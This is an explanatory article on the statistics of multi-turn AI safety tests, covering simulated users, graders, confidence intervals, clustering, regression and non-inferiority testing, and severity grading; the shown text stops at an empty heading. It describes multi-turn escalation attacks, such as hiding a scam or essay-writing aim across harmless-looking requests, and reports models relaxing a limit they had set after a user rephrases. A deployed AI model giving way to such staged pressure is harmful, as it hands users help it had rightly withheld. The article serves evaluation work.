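# Statistical Evaluation of Multi-Turn Safety Tests and the Effect of Severity Grading

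## How simulated conversations are used to test a model's safety

A multi-turn safety test measures how a language model behaves over a whole conversation. A second language model, the simulated user, plays a person with a goal, often a harmful one, and the two models exchange messages for several rounds. A grader, who may be a person or another language model, then reads the transcript and decides whether the tested model behaved acceptably. Developers run these tests before releasing a new model, in categories such as child safety, violent extremism, and suicide and self-harm, and publish the results as percentages.

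*Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its capabilities. Anthropic uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards to ship with it. The guide explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

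### Why single prompts miss some failures

In the simplest safety test, evaluators send a model one message and grade its answer. They can run thousands of such prompts in several languages and give every model exactly the same input. But this test can't show a purpose that emerges over several messages, and someone who wants help with something harmful has good reason to spread out their requests. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* retells an example from Anthropic's guide, in which a user works toward a romance scam while claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless on its own, but the conversation as a whole points to a plan to target vulnerable people.

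A model can also fail by refusing a request and then, two messages later, providing part of what it had refused after the user rephrases the request or supplies a reason. Anthropic's policy experts saw this when they read test transcripts for the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a new model). The model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A single-prompt test can't detect the second pattern, because there is no earlier limit for the model to relax.

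*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compares how three models responded to the same harmful aims when each was stated in full in a single request and when a conversation approached it in steps. All three models gave much more harmful answers in the conversations. Much of this effect presumably comes from concealing the aim, since a request that states its whole aim is the easiest kind to refuse.

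Testing models on single prompts still gives some indication of which are safer. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark on risks to teenagers, found a correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on single prompts and in conversations (a value of 1 would mean the same order). But one model ranked sixth on single prompts and first in conversations, and another fell from third to eighth. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but a developer who used only single prompts would have ranked a different model as the safest.

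### The procedure from scenario to rate

In the procedure described in Anthropic's 2026 system card, for example, the company's policy experts first write scenarios, each of which specifies a simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics. A new set of tests on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, has sixteen scenarios. In some, the simulated user wants a network of fictitious citizens to deploy on live platforms; in others, the user wants profiles of dissidents and activists. Many of the requests look like ordinary office work, such as debugging code or editing copy, and the deceptive purpose emerges over several messages.

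Next, a language model turns the scenario into a conversation by writing the user's messages. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6, one of its older models, for this. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, one scenario can produce many different conversations. Anthropic generates ten conversations from each influence-operations scenario, 160 in all.

The tested model then replies to each message as it would to a person. Anthropic tests the model on its own, as outside programmers use it through the company's developer interface, and also with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the consumer app claude.ai places before every conversation. Both tests leave out further safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, that the company uses in production. A score therefore applies to the model in a particular setting, and the finished product may do better.

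Once the conversation is over, the grader compares it with a rubric, a written statement of what counts as acceptable in that category. Rubrics differ in strictness. Under the influence-operations rubric, partial help toward a harmful outcome counts as harmful even if the model doesn't complete the request. A refusal can also fail. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by the journalist Ryan, quotes Anthropic's view that with a user in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." Anthropic warns against comparing scores across categories because each has its own rubric. For example, a model that scores 90% on election integrity and 60% on self-harm is not necessarily safer on elections.

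Anthropic explains in a separate account of its safeguards that its own models grade the responses in its safety evaluations, with additional human review. Using models as graders makes large tests affordable but adds a source of error. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises outside researchers who apply for its grants to check graders against human experts' labels and to consider grading with a different model from the ones under test.

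Finally, the evaluators calculate the appropriate response rate, which is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved acceptably throughout. If it did so in 136 of 160 conversations, the rate is 85%.

Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, starts from short instructions in plain language. Its graders score each conversation on several dimensions and pick out the most worrying transcripts for people to read. In a pilot, Anthropic used 111 such instructions to test 14 models. Such a tool suits a broad search for problems, whereas a fixed set of scenarios with one pass-or-fail verdict makes it easier to compare one version of a model with the next.

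### Scripted and adaptive users

The simulated user in Anthropic's procedure is adaptive, meaning it reads the tested model's last reply before writing its next message. A scripted user instead sends messages written in advance, regardless of how the model replies.

Scripts make models easier to compare because each model receives identical messages. But a script can't adapt when the tested model does something its author did not foresee. The model's questions go unanswered, and if it refuses at the second message, the third may still thank it for its help. In *SAGE*, a testing framework from Microsoft, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) make this objection to earlier multi-turn benchmarks and add that fixed tests become less informative as models improve or as the test items leak into training data. Their simulated users know the policy under test, and each has one of 32 personalities,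 so some push bluntly and others approach the subject more subtly.

Many tests combine the two approaches. The simulated users in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* follow a written plan that keeps their aim constant, but they adapt the wording of each message to the tested model's earlier replies.

A model that simulates an adaptive user must be willing and able to play the part, and it must resemble a person. Jindal and colleagues rejected several candidate models because they attacked too directly, repeated themselves, lost track of the conversation or refused on safety grounds. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five experts rated the realism of six candidates across ten scenarios without knowing which model was which. The benchmark then used the winner, with the same prompts and settings, for every tested model. Keeping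 the simulated user fixed is important for fair comparison, because if it becomes more persuasive between two releases, the newer model may score lower without having become worse.

In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of chatbots that play a friend or partner, the simulated user is given the risk category and instructions on how to apply pressure. The tested model is given only its character description, the conversation so far and a fixed cue to respond. This keeps the test's purpose out of the model's instructions, although a model may still guess from the conversation that it is being tested.

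### One conversation from start to grade

Suppose a school offers its pupils a homework assistant that is allowed to explain, suggest and correct, but not to write text that a pupil will hand in for a mark. To test this, a teacher writes a scenario in which the user is a tired sixteen-year-old with an essay on the Dutch tulip trade due tomorrow. The user wants the assistant to write the essay, starts with innocent questions and, if refused, asks for smaller pieces.

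The simulated user first asks why tulip prices rose so fast in the 1630s, and the assistant explains. The user then asks for an outline, and the assistant provides one. Next, the user mentions the deadline and asks for the finished essay. The assistant declines and offers to comment on a draft instead. It has handled every request correctly so far, so it would get the top score if the test ended here.

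In the fourth message, the simulated user asks for an opening paragraph, "just to see the style." The assistant writes one on the essay's exact topic that the user could hand in. When the user asks for the second paragraph, the assistant declines again, and in its sixth reply it suggests two books.

The grader applies the teacher's rubric to the transcript and finds five of the six replies acceptable. The fourth is not, because the assistant relaxed a limit it had set one message earlier. The whole conversation fails under a rule that requires every reply to be acceptable.

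### Counting failed turns or failed conversations

The homework assistant does fairly well if each reply is counted separately, since five of its six replies, or 83%, were acceptable. Counting conversations instead of replies can change a score substantially, even when the judgment of each reply stays the same.

Anthropic measures the percentage of conversations with no inappropriate replies, so a single one fails the whole conversation. Jindal and colleagues instead report a "defect rate," the percentage of conversations with at least one harmful turn. Both measures count a single bad reply as a failure because a user who gets dangerous instructions in one reply has them, however careful the other replies were. Longer conversations are more likely to fail, since each reply is another chance to do so. If each reply independently had a 2% chance of being inappropriate, about 11% of conversations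 with six replies would fail, and about 18% of those with ten.

This arithmetic makes it risky to compare single-turn and multi-turn scores directly. On child safety, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.90% of harmful single prompts but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 84% of conversations. Some of that gap may reflect real weakness under sustained pressure, but some arises because a conversation contains many replies. The two tests also use different material.

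Averaging the scores, by contrast, lets good replies offset bad ones, which makes sense for minor faults and much less for serious ones. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, scores each reply for safety from −3 to 3 and passes a conversation if the average is at least 2.8 (it sets a separate bar for helpfulness). If the tulip paragraph scored 1 and the other five replies scored 3, the conversation would average 2.67 and fail. With four more replies scoring 3, the average would rise to 2.8 and the conversation would pass, even though it contained the same lapse.

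Counting replies may also lead evaluators to overestimate how much data they have. A test with 160 conversations of six replies contains 960 replies, but replies within a conversation depend on one another. This problem, known as clustering, also affects conversations from the same scenario. Ten conversations with the tired pupil would give the school less information than one conversation with each of ten different pupils.

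### The statistics needed to read a score

Suppose the school writes more scenarios, runs 160 conversations and finds a rate of 85%. It runs the test again the next day, with the same assistant, scenarios and rubric, and gets 82%. The rate differs because the simulated user phrased things differently and the assistant's replies varied, so a few borderline conversations got the opposite result.

The school wants to know the true rate, the rate it would find if it could run an endless number of conversations of this kind. Any actual test gives only an estimate, and sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the true rate that comes from using a limited sample. With 160 unrelated conversations, an assistant whose true rate is 85% would usually score between about 80% and 90%.

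A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the measured rate. Evaluators usually choose a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of cases if they repeated the test many times. The margin of error is half the width of the interval, so 84% ± 6% means 78% to 90%. The interval covers only sampling error. A grader who overlooks subtle lapses, or a simulated user who behaves unlike any real person, can shift the score without widening the interval.

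A difference between two versions of a model is statistically significant if a gap at least that large would rarely appear between two models with the same true rate. The usual threshold is less than 5% of the time. A significant difference is not necessarily important, because a very large test can detect a trivial one. With small safety tests, a more common mistake is to conclude that the new version is as safe as the old one because the test found no significant difference.

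Whether a test supports a conclusion of no difference depends on its power, the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports a follow-up experiment on whether edits that make the simulated user's typing look more natural affect the results. There were 19 failures in 36 conversations with the edits and 18 in 36 without. These counts are consistent with no effect, but with so few conversations, they are also consistent with a true effect of ten percentage points in either direction.

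Developers face the same difficulty with each release. Suppose a new version of the homework assistant scores 80% where the old one scored 85%. The drop may be a regression, meaning a real decline in that category, or ordinary variation between runs. The teacher then reads the failures and finds that the old version wrote entire essays, while the new one fails more often but never writes more than an opening paragraph. Evaluators need to determine when a lower score shows that a model is worse, and how grading failures by severity, instead of counting them equally, affects the verdict.

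## How to judge whether a new version is worse in one category

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model in one category, using sixteen scenarios and ten conversations per scenario for each version. The old version behaves acceptably in 144 of the 160 conversations, or 90%, and the new version in 136, or 85%. The developer first has to work out how far each score could be from the true rate.

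### The margin of error of a single rate

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a rate p from n independent conversations,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives this formula for tests with pass-or-fail scores. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar questions, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on all of them.

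The old version's standard error is 2.4 percentage points. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the center, so the margin of error is 4.6 points and the interval runs from 85.4% to 94.6%. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many conversations.

This calculation relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. The approximation is poor when n is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%, and safety tests often have both a small n and an extreme rate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

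Their simulated rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Safety scores tend to be near 100%, where the approximation can be much less accurate. If a model's true rate is 97.5%, for example, a test of 40 conversations will contain no failures 36% of the time. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. With one, two or three failures in 40, the interval extends past 100%.

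The Wilson interval avoids both problems. Instead of calculating the standard error from the measured rate, it includes every true rate that would put the measured rate within 1.96 of its own standard errors. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The center of the interval is the rate you would get after adding about two acceptable and two failed conversations to the data, which pulls it away from 0% and 100%.

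A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the evaluators believed about the rate before the test. If they considered every rate equally likely, then after s acceptable and f failed conversations their belief follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. The methods compare as follows:

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
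|---|---|---|---|
| 144 of 160 acceptable | 85.4% to 94.6% | 84.4% to 93.8% | 84.4% to 93.7% |
| 39 of 40 acceptable | 92.7% to 102.3% | 87.1% to 99.6% | 87.1% to 99.4% |
| 40 of 40 acceptable | 100% to 100% | 91.2% to 100% | 91.4% to 99.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either alternative. The choice of method matters little for a result of 144 of 160 but a lot for 40 of 40. When a rate is close to 0% or 100%, a good interval is lopsided. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a study of how models respond to risky prompts, reports a rate of 3.20% (40 of 1,250 cases), with a Wilson interval from 2.36% to 4.33%. The interval extends further up than down because a rate this low has little room to be lower.

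A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n acceptable conversations in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. After 160 conversations without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.9%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

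### Conversations from the same scenario

All these formulas assume independent conversations. But if a scenario has an unusually persuasive cover story, most of its ten conversations may fail together. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this likeness. It is 0 if conversations from the same scenario are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always get the same verdict. With m conversations per scenario, clustering multiplies the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) by the design effect:

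design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.3 and m is 10, the design effect is 3.7. The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of 3.7, from 4.6 to 8.9 points, and the 160 conversations provide as much information as 43 independent ones. The table shows the margin of error in percentage points, at a rate of 90%, for several ways of dividing the conversations.

| Scenarios × conversations | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
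|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 × 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 32 × 5 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 16 × 10 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| 16 × 20 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| 32 × 10 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.9 |

At ρ = 0.3, doubling the number of conversations per scenario reduces the margin only from 8.9 to 8.5 points, while doubling the number of scenarios reduces it to 6.3. With sixteen scenarios, the margin can't fall below about 8 points, no matter how many conversations the developer generates. New scenarios cost more than new conversations because experts have to write them.

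The larger margin applies to claims about the whole category, because those claims treat the sixteen scenarios as a sample of all the scenarios experts might have written. If the developer only wants to know how the model does on these sixteen, differences between scenarios add no uncertainty, and the margin is 3.9 points.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a ρ of about 0.74 for mathematics problems made from the same template, but about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. With 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With 100 problems from ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time.

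Evaluators commonly account for clustering after a test in one of two ways. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which increase when results from the same cluster deviate from the average in the same direction. On three well-known benchmarks, they were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times as large as ordinary standard errors. The other method is the cluster bootstrap, in which evaluators repeatedly draw whole clusters at random, with replacement, and recalculate the score for each sample. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, used 2,000 such samples and kept all translations and variants of each original prompt together.

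Both methods need more clusters than many safety tests have. In Qiu's experiments, cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked at every size they tried. An interval from sixteen scenarios is probably somewhat too narrow.

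Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the clustered mathematics tests. A developer who has run the same scenarios on several earlier models already has the data needed to estimate ρ, although ρ can differ between models.

Treating replies in the same conversation as independent can also produce false findings. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, looked for links between measurements of individual turns and signs of manipulation in 202 conversations. Of 81 links that appeared significant under that assumption, 34 (42%) were no longer significant after a correction for clustering within conversations. The conversations came from only five users, so the exact percentage may not generalize. Schessl also surveyed about 30 papers that report turn-level statistics,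 and 26 made no such correction. Giving each conversation a single verdict avoids this problem.

### The difference between two versions

If the two versions' scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²).

If the old version scores 90% and the new one 85%, each on 160 independent conversations, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points. The measured change is −5 points with a 95% margin of error of 7.2 points, so the interval runs from about −12 to +2. The new version could be much worse or slightly better. If results within a scenario have a correlation ρ of 0.3 and each version was tested on its own sixteen scenarios, the interval widens to between −19 and +9.

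The test was never likely to settle the matter. If the true rates really are 90% and 85%, a test of this size finds a significant difference only 27% of the time. To find one 80% of the time, the usual target for power, the developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations per version, where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. This comes to about 683. A low-powered test also exaggerates the regressions it does detect. With 160 conversations per version, a drop has to measure about seven points to be significant, so a significant result would overstate a true fall of five.

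Solving the formula for the difference gives the smallest difference that a test of a given size can detect. With 160 independent conversations per version and a starting rate of 90%, that difference is about 11 points. In its guidance for wellbeing evaluations, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests, as a rough guide. At that minimum, a test could reliably detect only drops of about 15 points or more. Anthropic suggests 1,000 items for simpler single-turn tests, close to the 969 questions that Miller calculates for detecting a three-point difference in a worked example.

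*Mind the GAP* (2026), a safety study of models that operate software tools, had about 252 runs per model and condition and reports a smallest detectable difference of 10 to 13 points. It acknowledges that its significance test ignores the correlation between repeated runs of the same scenario, which makes the test too lenient. When the researchers kept only one run per configuration as a check, 13 of the 16 significant results remained significant. The three that didn't were the smallest effects, the kind a developer looking for small regressions needs to detect.

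Checking whether the two intervals overlap can't replace the calculation, because two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the scores exceeds the sum of their margins. A significant difference requires a smaller gap, because the errors in two independent scores partly cancel out and the margin of the difference is smaller than that sum. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that reading overlapping error bars by eye "does not answer the question." *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method for evaluating language models, nevertheless recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap.

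With 400 independent conversations per version, for example, scores of 90% and 85% have 95% confidence intervals of 87.1% to 92.9% and 81.5% to 88.5%. These intervals overlap, yet the interval for the difference runs from −9.6 to −0.4 percentage points, which excludes zero. When two scores have similar standard errors, raising an alarm only if their intervals don't overlap amounts to testing at the 0.6% level instead of the 5% level. That standard is so strict that it misses many real regressions.

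The opposite mistake is to check whether the new score falls inside the old version's interval. In the 160-conversation example, 85% is just below the old version's lower limit of 85.4%, so the new version would appear worse. This check treats the new score as exact, so it would raise a false alarm about one time in six if the two versions were equally good.

A Bayesian analysis of the same data can estimate the probability that the new version is worse. Bowyer and colleagues show how to do this by drawing random values from each version's Beta distribution and counting how often one exceeds the other. With 144 and 136 acceptable conversations out of 160, the new version has a 91% probability of being worse, assuming independent conversations and a prior under which all rates are equally likely. This is consistent with the lack of a significant difference, because a regression can be likely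 without the evidence being strong enough to pass a 5% test.

### Pairing by scenario

Comparisons become more precise if both versions take the same test. Some questions are harder than others, and when both versions face the same questions, this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. If r is the correlation between the two versions' scores on individual items, the standard error of the difference becomes

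√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂).

Miller calls the improvement "free," since it requires no additional data.

For pass-or-fail results, evaluators can use McNemar's test, which depends only on the items where the two versions disagree. If neither version is better, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted the test to detect whether a compressed model has become worse than the original.

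Suppose the old and new versions answer the same 160 scripted conversations, and the old one scores 90% and the new one 85%. If the new version fails 11 conversations that the old one passed and passes 3 that the old one failed, a split at least this unfavorable would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 20 new failures and 12 new passes, the scores are the same but the probability is 11%. Readers can't distinguish these cases if the developer publishes only the two scores.

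On benchmarks with more than 20,000 questions in total, Kübler and colleagues detected drops as small as 0.3 points. They also found that rerunning an unchanged model, or running it on different hardware, reversed the verdict on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions. To save money, they suggest removing questions whose verdict rarely changes, which cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative questions. This is risky for safety tests, because a new kind of failure may first appear in a scenario that every earlier model has passed.

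Adaptive conversations don't allow this kind of pairing because they diverge after the tested model's first reply. With the old homework assistant, the simulated pupil's fourth message may ask for an opening paragraph because the assistant has just refused to write the essay. With the new assistant, the pupil's fourth message may still be about the outline. Comparing the two fourth replies would mean comparing answers to different questions. Whole conversations can't be matched by number either. The third conversation generated from a scenario for one version doesn't correspond to the third generated for the other, because the two sets share only the scenario.

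Evaluators can therefore calculate each version's rate in each scenario, subtract one from the other, and analyze the sixteen differences. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), a study of how training models toward different characters affects their safety, takes this approach. Each model gave at least 240 responses to each of ten prompts, but the study bases its overall comparison on ten differences because "ten prompts are not 2,460 independent observations."

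In the example with ρ = 0.3, suppose scenario difficulty affects both versions equally and so cancels out in the differences. Only the random variation within each scenario remains, which gives the sixteen differences a standard deviation of about 12 points. Dividing by the square root of 16 and multiplying by 2.13, which replaces 1.96 for so few observations, gives a margin of 6.6 points, compared with 13.9 without pairing. The interval now runs from about −12 to +2, roughly as it did with independent conversations.

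Running more conversations from the same scenarios barely improves the estimate of a single rate, but it does improve a paired comparison. With 20 conversations per scenario instead of ten, the margin in this example falls to 4.6 points. The benefit is smaller if the new version has improved in some scenarios and become worse in others, because pairing doesn't remove that variation between scenarios.

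### Testing many categories at once

Developers usually compare versions in many categories, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. If a new version is unchanged in twelve categories and the developer tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The developer calculates a p-value for each category, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the versions were equally good. With 12 categories, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/12, the next smallest below 0.05/11, and so on. The developer flags categories in this order until one misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories. The developer compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/12, the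 second smallest with 0.05 × 2/12, and so on, then flags the category with the largest p-value that meets its threshold and every category with a smaller p-value.

Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.003, 0.006, 0.011, 0.016 and 0.04, and the other seven are above 0.05. Without a correction, the developer flags all five categories. Holm's method flags only the first, because 0.006 is above 0.05/11. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four.

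Fewer false alarms mean more missed regressions. With 160 independent conversations per version, the chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% is only 27% without correction. At the strictest of Holm's thresholds, it is about 7%, and reaching 80% power would take about 1,200 conversations per version instead of 683. Benjamini–Hochberg misses fewer regressions than Holm's method when several categories have become worse, because each small p-value makes the threshold for the next more lenient. If only one category has become worse, it offers little advantage.

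Large effects usually remain significant after these corrections. In *Mind the GAP*, where the differences ranged from 21 to 57 points, 16 of 18 comparisons remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which applies Holm's strictest threshold to every test. Arawjo warns that corrections such as Bonferroni can be stricter than necessary when the comparisons share test items.

A developer can also ask whether the model has become worse anywhere at all. Kübler and colleagues compare three tests for this question:

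- The pooled test combines all categories into one large sample. It works best when a model has become slightly worse everywhere. A five-point drop in one of twelve equal categories would lower the overall score by only 0.4 points, which the test would almost certainly miss.
- The max drop test looks at the category with the strongest evidence of a decline and accounts for having selected it from many. It works best for a regression in a single category.
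- Fisher's method combines the p-values from all categories, and its performance is usually between the other two.

In one experiment, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.11 points overall. The pooled test showed no significant change (p = 0.21), but the other two tests gave p-values of about 0.01. Safety regressions may often be limited to certain categories, so an unchanged average is weak evidence that every category is unchanged.

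Hierarchical models assume that the categories have something in common. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses such models for AI evaluations with small budgets. Each test item has its own underlying success rate, drawn from a shared distribution that the model estimates from the data. The paper applies this approach to tasks and prompt templates, but a developer could also apply it to the change in each risk category. The estimate for each category would then fall between its own measured change and the average across all categories, with noisier measurements moving further toward the average.

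Suppose the average change across categories is −1 point and the measured change in one category is −5, with a standard error of 3.7. If true changes typically differ from the average by only 2 points, the model's estimate for this category is −1.9. If they typically differ by 6 points, it is −3.9. This shrinkage reduces false alarms without an explicit correction and makes the estimates more accurate on average. However, when only one of twelve categories has become worse, the model treats much of that decline as noise. Twelve categories also provide little information about how much true changes vary, so the estimates may depend heavily on the prior.

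### What "no significant difference" leaves open

*Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language agents, states, "Non-significance does not establish equivalence." In the 160-conversation example, the difference between the versions is not significant, but the interval includes a drop of 12 points.

A non-inferiority test can show that the new version is not much worse. The evaluators first choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they will tolerate. They then test whether the data rule out a worsening at least that large. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out such a test for clustered data. In practice, the new version passes if the whole 95% interval for the change lies above the negative of the margin. An interval from −12 to +2 would pass with a margin of 15 points and fail with a margin of 5 or 10.

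Small tests make non-inferiority hard to show. If both versions scored exactly 90% on 160 independent conversations each, the interval for the difference would be −6.6 to +6.6 points, and the new version would still fail with a five-point margin. If the versions are truly equal, a test needs about 565 conversations per version to give the new one an 80% chance of passing with that margin, and about 1,570 with a three-point margin.

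*Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of agents that must follow policies, shows the effect of insufficient data. It tested whether a modified agent remained useful, using a margin of 10 percentage points and only 15 tasks. Four of six variants failed because their intervals were wider than the margin, which the study describes as a lack of power and not evidence of harm. Two runs of the same configuration moved in opposite directions, by 13 points each.

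*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, allows three verdicts. A new version fails if the difference is significant and large enough to matter. It passes if the difference is not significant and the test had enough power. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. This prevents a tiny test from producing a pass, but it is more lenient than a non-inferiority test. With 683 conversations per version and a threshold of five points, a drop from 90% to 87.3% would count as a pass. The confidence interval for that drop extends to −6.1, so the data don't rule out a decline of more than five points.

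Evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the data, since otherwise they could pick one that the result satisfies. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, says the margin should be based on the smallest difference that matters in practice, and that it should be smaller when a wrong action would do serious harm. A five-point fall also increases failures by a larger proportion when the starting rate is higher. A fall from 90% to 85% increases failures by half, while a fall from 99% to 94% makes them six times as common.

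### Who should bear the burden of proof

An ordinary significance test assumes that the new version is no worse until the data show otherwise, and a non-inferiority test assumes the opposite. The choice between them can matter more to a release decision than any of the calculations, because small samples usually provide too little evidence to overturn the starting assumption.

The main argument for making developers show non-inferiority is that a missed regression may expose many users to dangerous answers, which can be far worse than the extra testing or delay caused by a false alarm. Presuming the new version safe also gives developers an incentive to run fewer conversations, since they are then less likely to find a problem. Requiring them to show non-inferiority removes that incentive, because running fewer conversations makes approval harder.

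The main argument against this standard is that meeting it may require an impractical amount of testing. Suppose a new version is exactly as safe as the old one in twelve categories, and each non-inferiority test has 80% power. The chance of passing all twelve is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Raising that chance to 95% with a five-point margin takes about 1,500 independent conversations per version in every category, and clustering could multiply that number. False alarms can also do harm. A developer might respond to one by making the model so cautious that it refuses legitimate requests, and delaying a release keeps the old version in use, with any faults the new one has corrected.

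*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) shows how much data a strict standard can require. Under its procedure, researchers can conclude that any new types of failure are rare only if the data rule out the alternative. With a sample of about 700,000, they could set the limit for "rare" at 0.00286%. Even then, the conclusion assumes that there are at most ten new types and that the search misses none that appears ten times or more.

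How much evidence is enough can also depend on how much worse one error is than the other. If missing a regression is nine times as bad as investigating a false alarm, an investigation is worthwhile whenever the probability of a regression exceeds 10%. In the 160-conversation example, that probability was 91%, so the developer should investigate even though the difference is not significant. But this rule is too sensitive if even a tiny decline counts as a regression, because the calculated probability would exceed 10% about nine times out of ten when the two versions are equally good. It makes more sense to use the probability that the decline exceeds the tolerated margin, which is about 50% here for a margin of five points.

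A two-stage test can keep missed regressions low by flagging categories on weak evidence and then retesting them. In the first stage, the developer might flag every category where a drop that large would occur by chance less than 20% of the time, which means a drop of about three points or more in the running example. This catches a true fall from 90% to 85% about 70% of the time instead of 27%, but if nothing has changed, it also flags two or three of the twelve categories by mistake. In the second stage, the developer runs 683 new conversations per version in each flagged category. The conversations have to be new because the categories were selected for their first-stage drops, which probably exaggerate the decline. When nothing has changed, the two stages take about 3,600 conversations per version on average, compared with 8,200 for running 683 in every category.

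Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a gradual decline. With a three-point margin, four releases in a row could each pass a non-inferiority test while the true rate falls by almost twelve points in total. Also comparing each new version with a fixed older version, on the same scenarios, would reveal the accumulated loss.

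## How severity grading can change or reverse a comparison

An appropriate response rate counts every failed conversation alike, whether the tested model gave a vague hint or complete instructions. Two versions of a model can therefore have the same rate and do very different amounts of harm. To distinguish them, graders can assign each failure a severity grade. Evaluators then have to decide what the grade measures, how to combine grades within a conversation, and how much worse one grade is than another. Any of these decisions can change which version looks safer.

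### Request severity and response severity

Request severity is how dangerous the request is, regardless of the model's answer, and response severity is how harmful the answer is. Suppose a user asks how to read a former partner's private messages. One model explains how to install hidden tracking software, while another mentions that such software exists and declines to say more. The request severity is the same in both cases, but the first answer is much more harmful.

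In *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, a language model scores the intent behind each request from 0 to 10, however well the user disguises it. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, and scores of 7 to 10 mean lethal or catastrophic harm. Labels like these help evaluators find out whether a model fails mainly on mild requests or on dangerous ones, a breakdown Anthropic asks for in its guidance on wellbeing evaluations. Because they grade requests, they can't show how much harm the answers would do.

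Prompt labels and response labels often differ. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 1,535 of 41,944 prompt-and-response pairs (3.7%) were harmful. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, human annotators graded prompts and responses on the same four-level scale. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Of the 40 responses that were more severe, 32 answered prompts that the annotators considered safe, so grading prompts alone would have missed them. Most of those 32 were mild, however, and every response in the highest grade followed a harmful prompt.

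### Scales and thresholds

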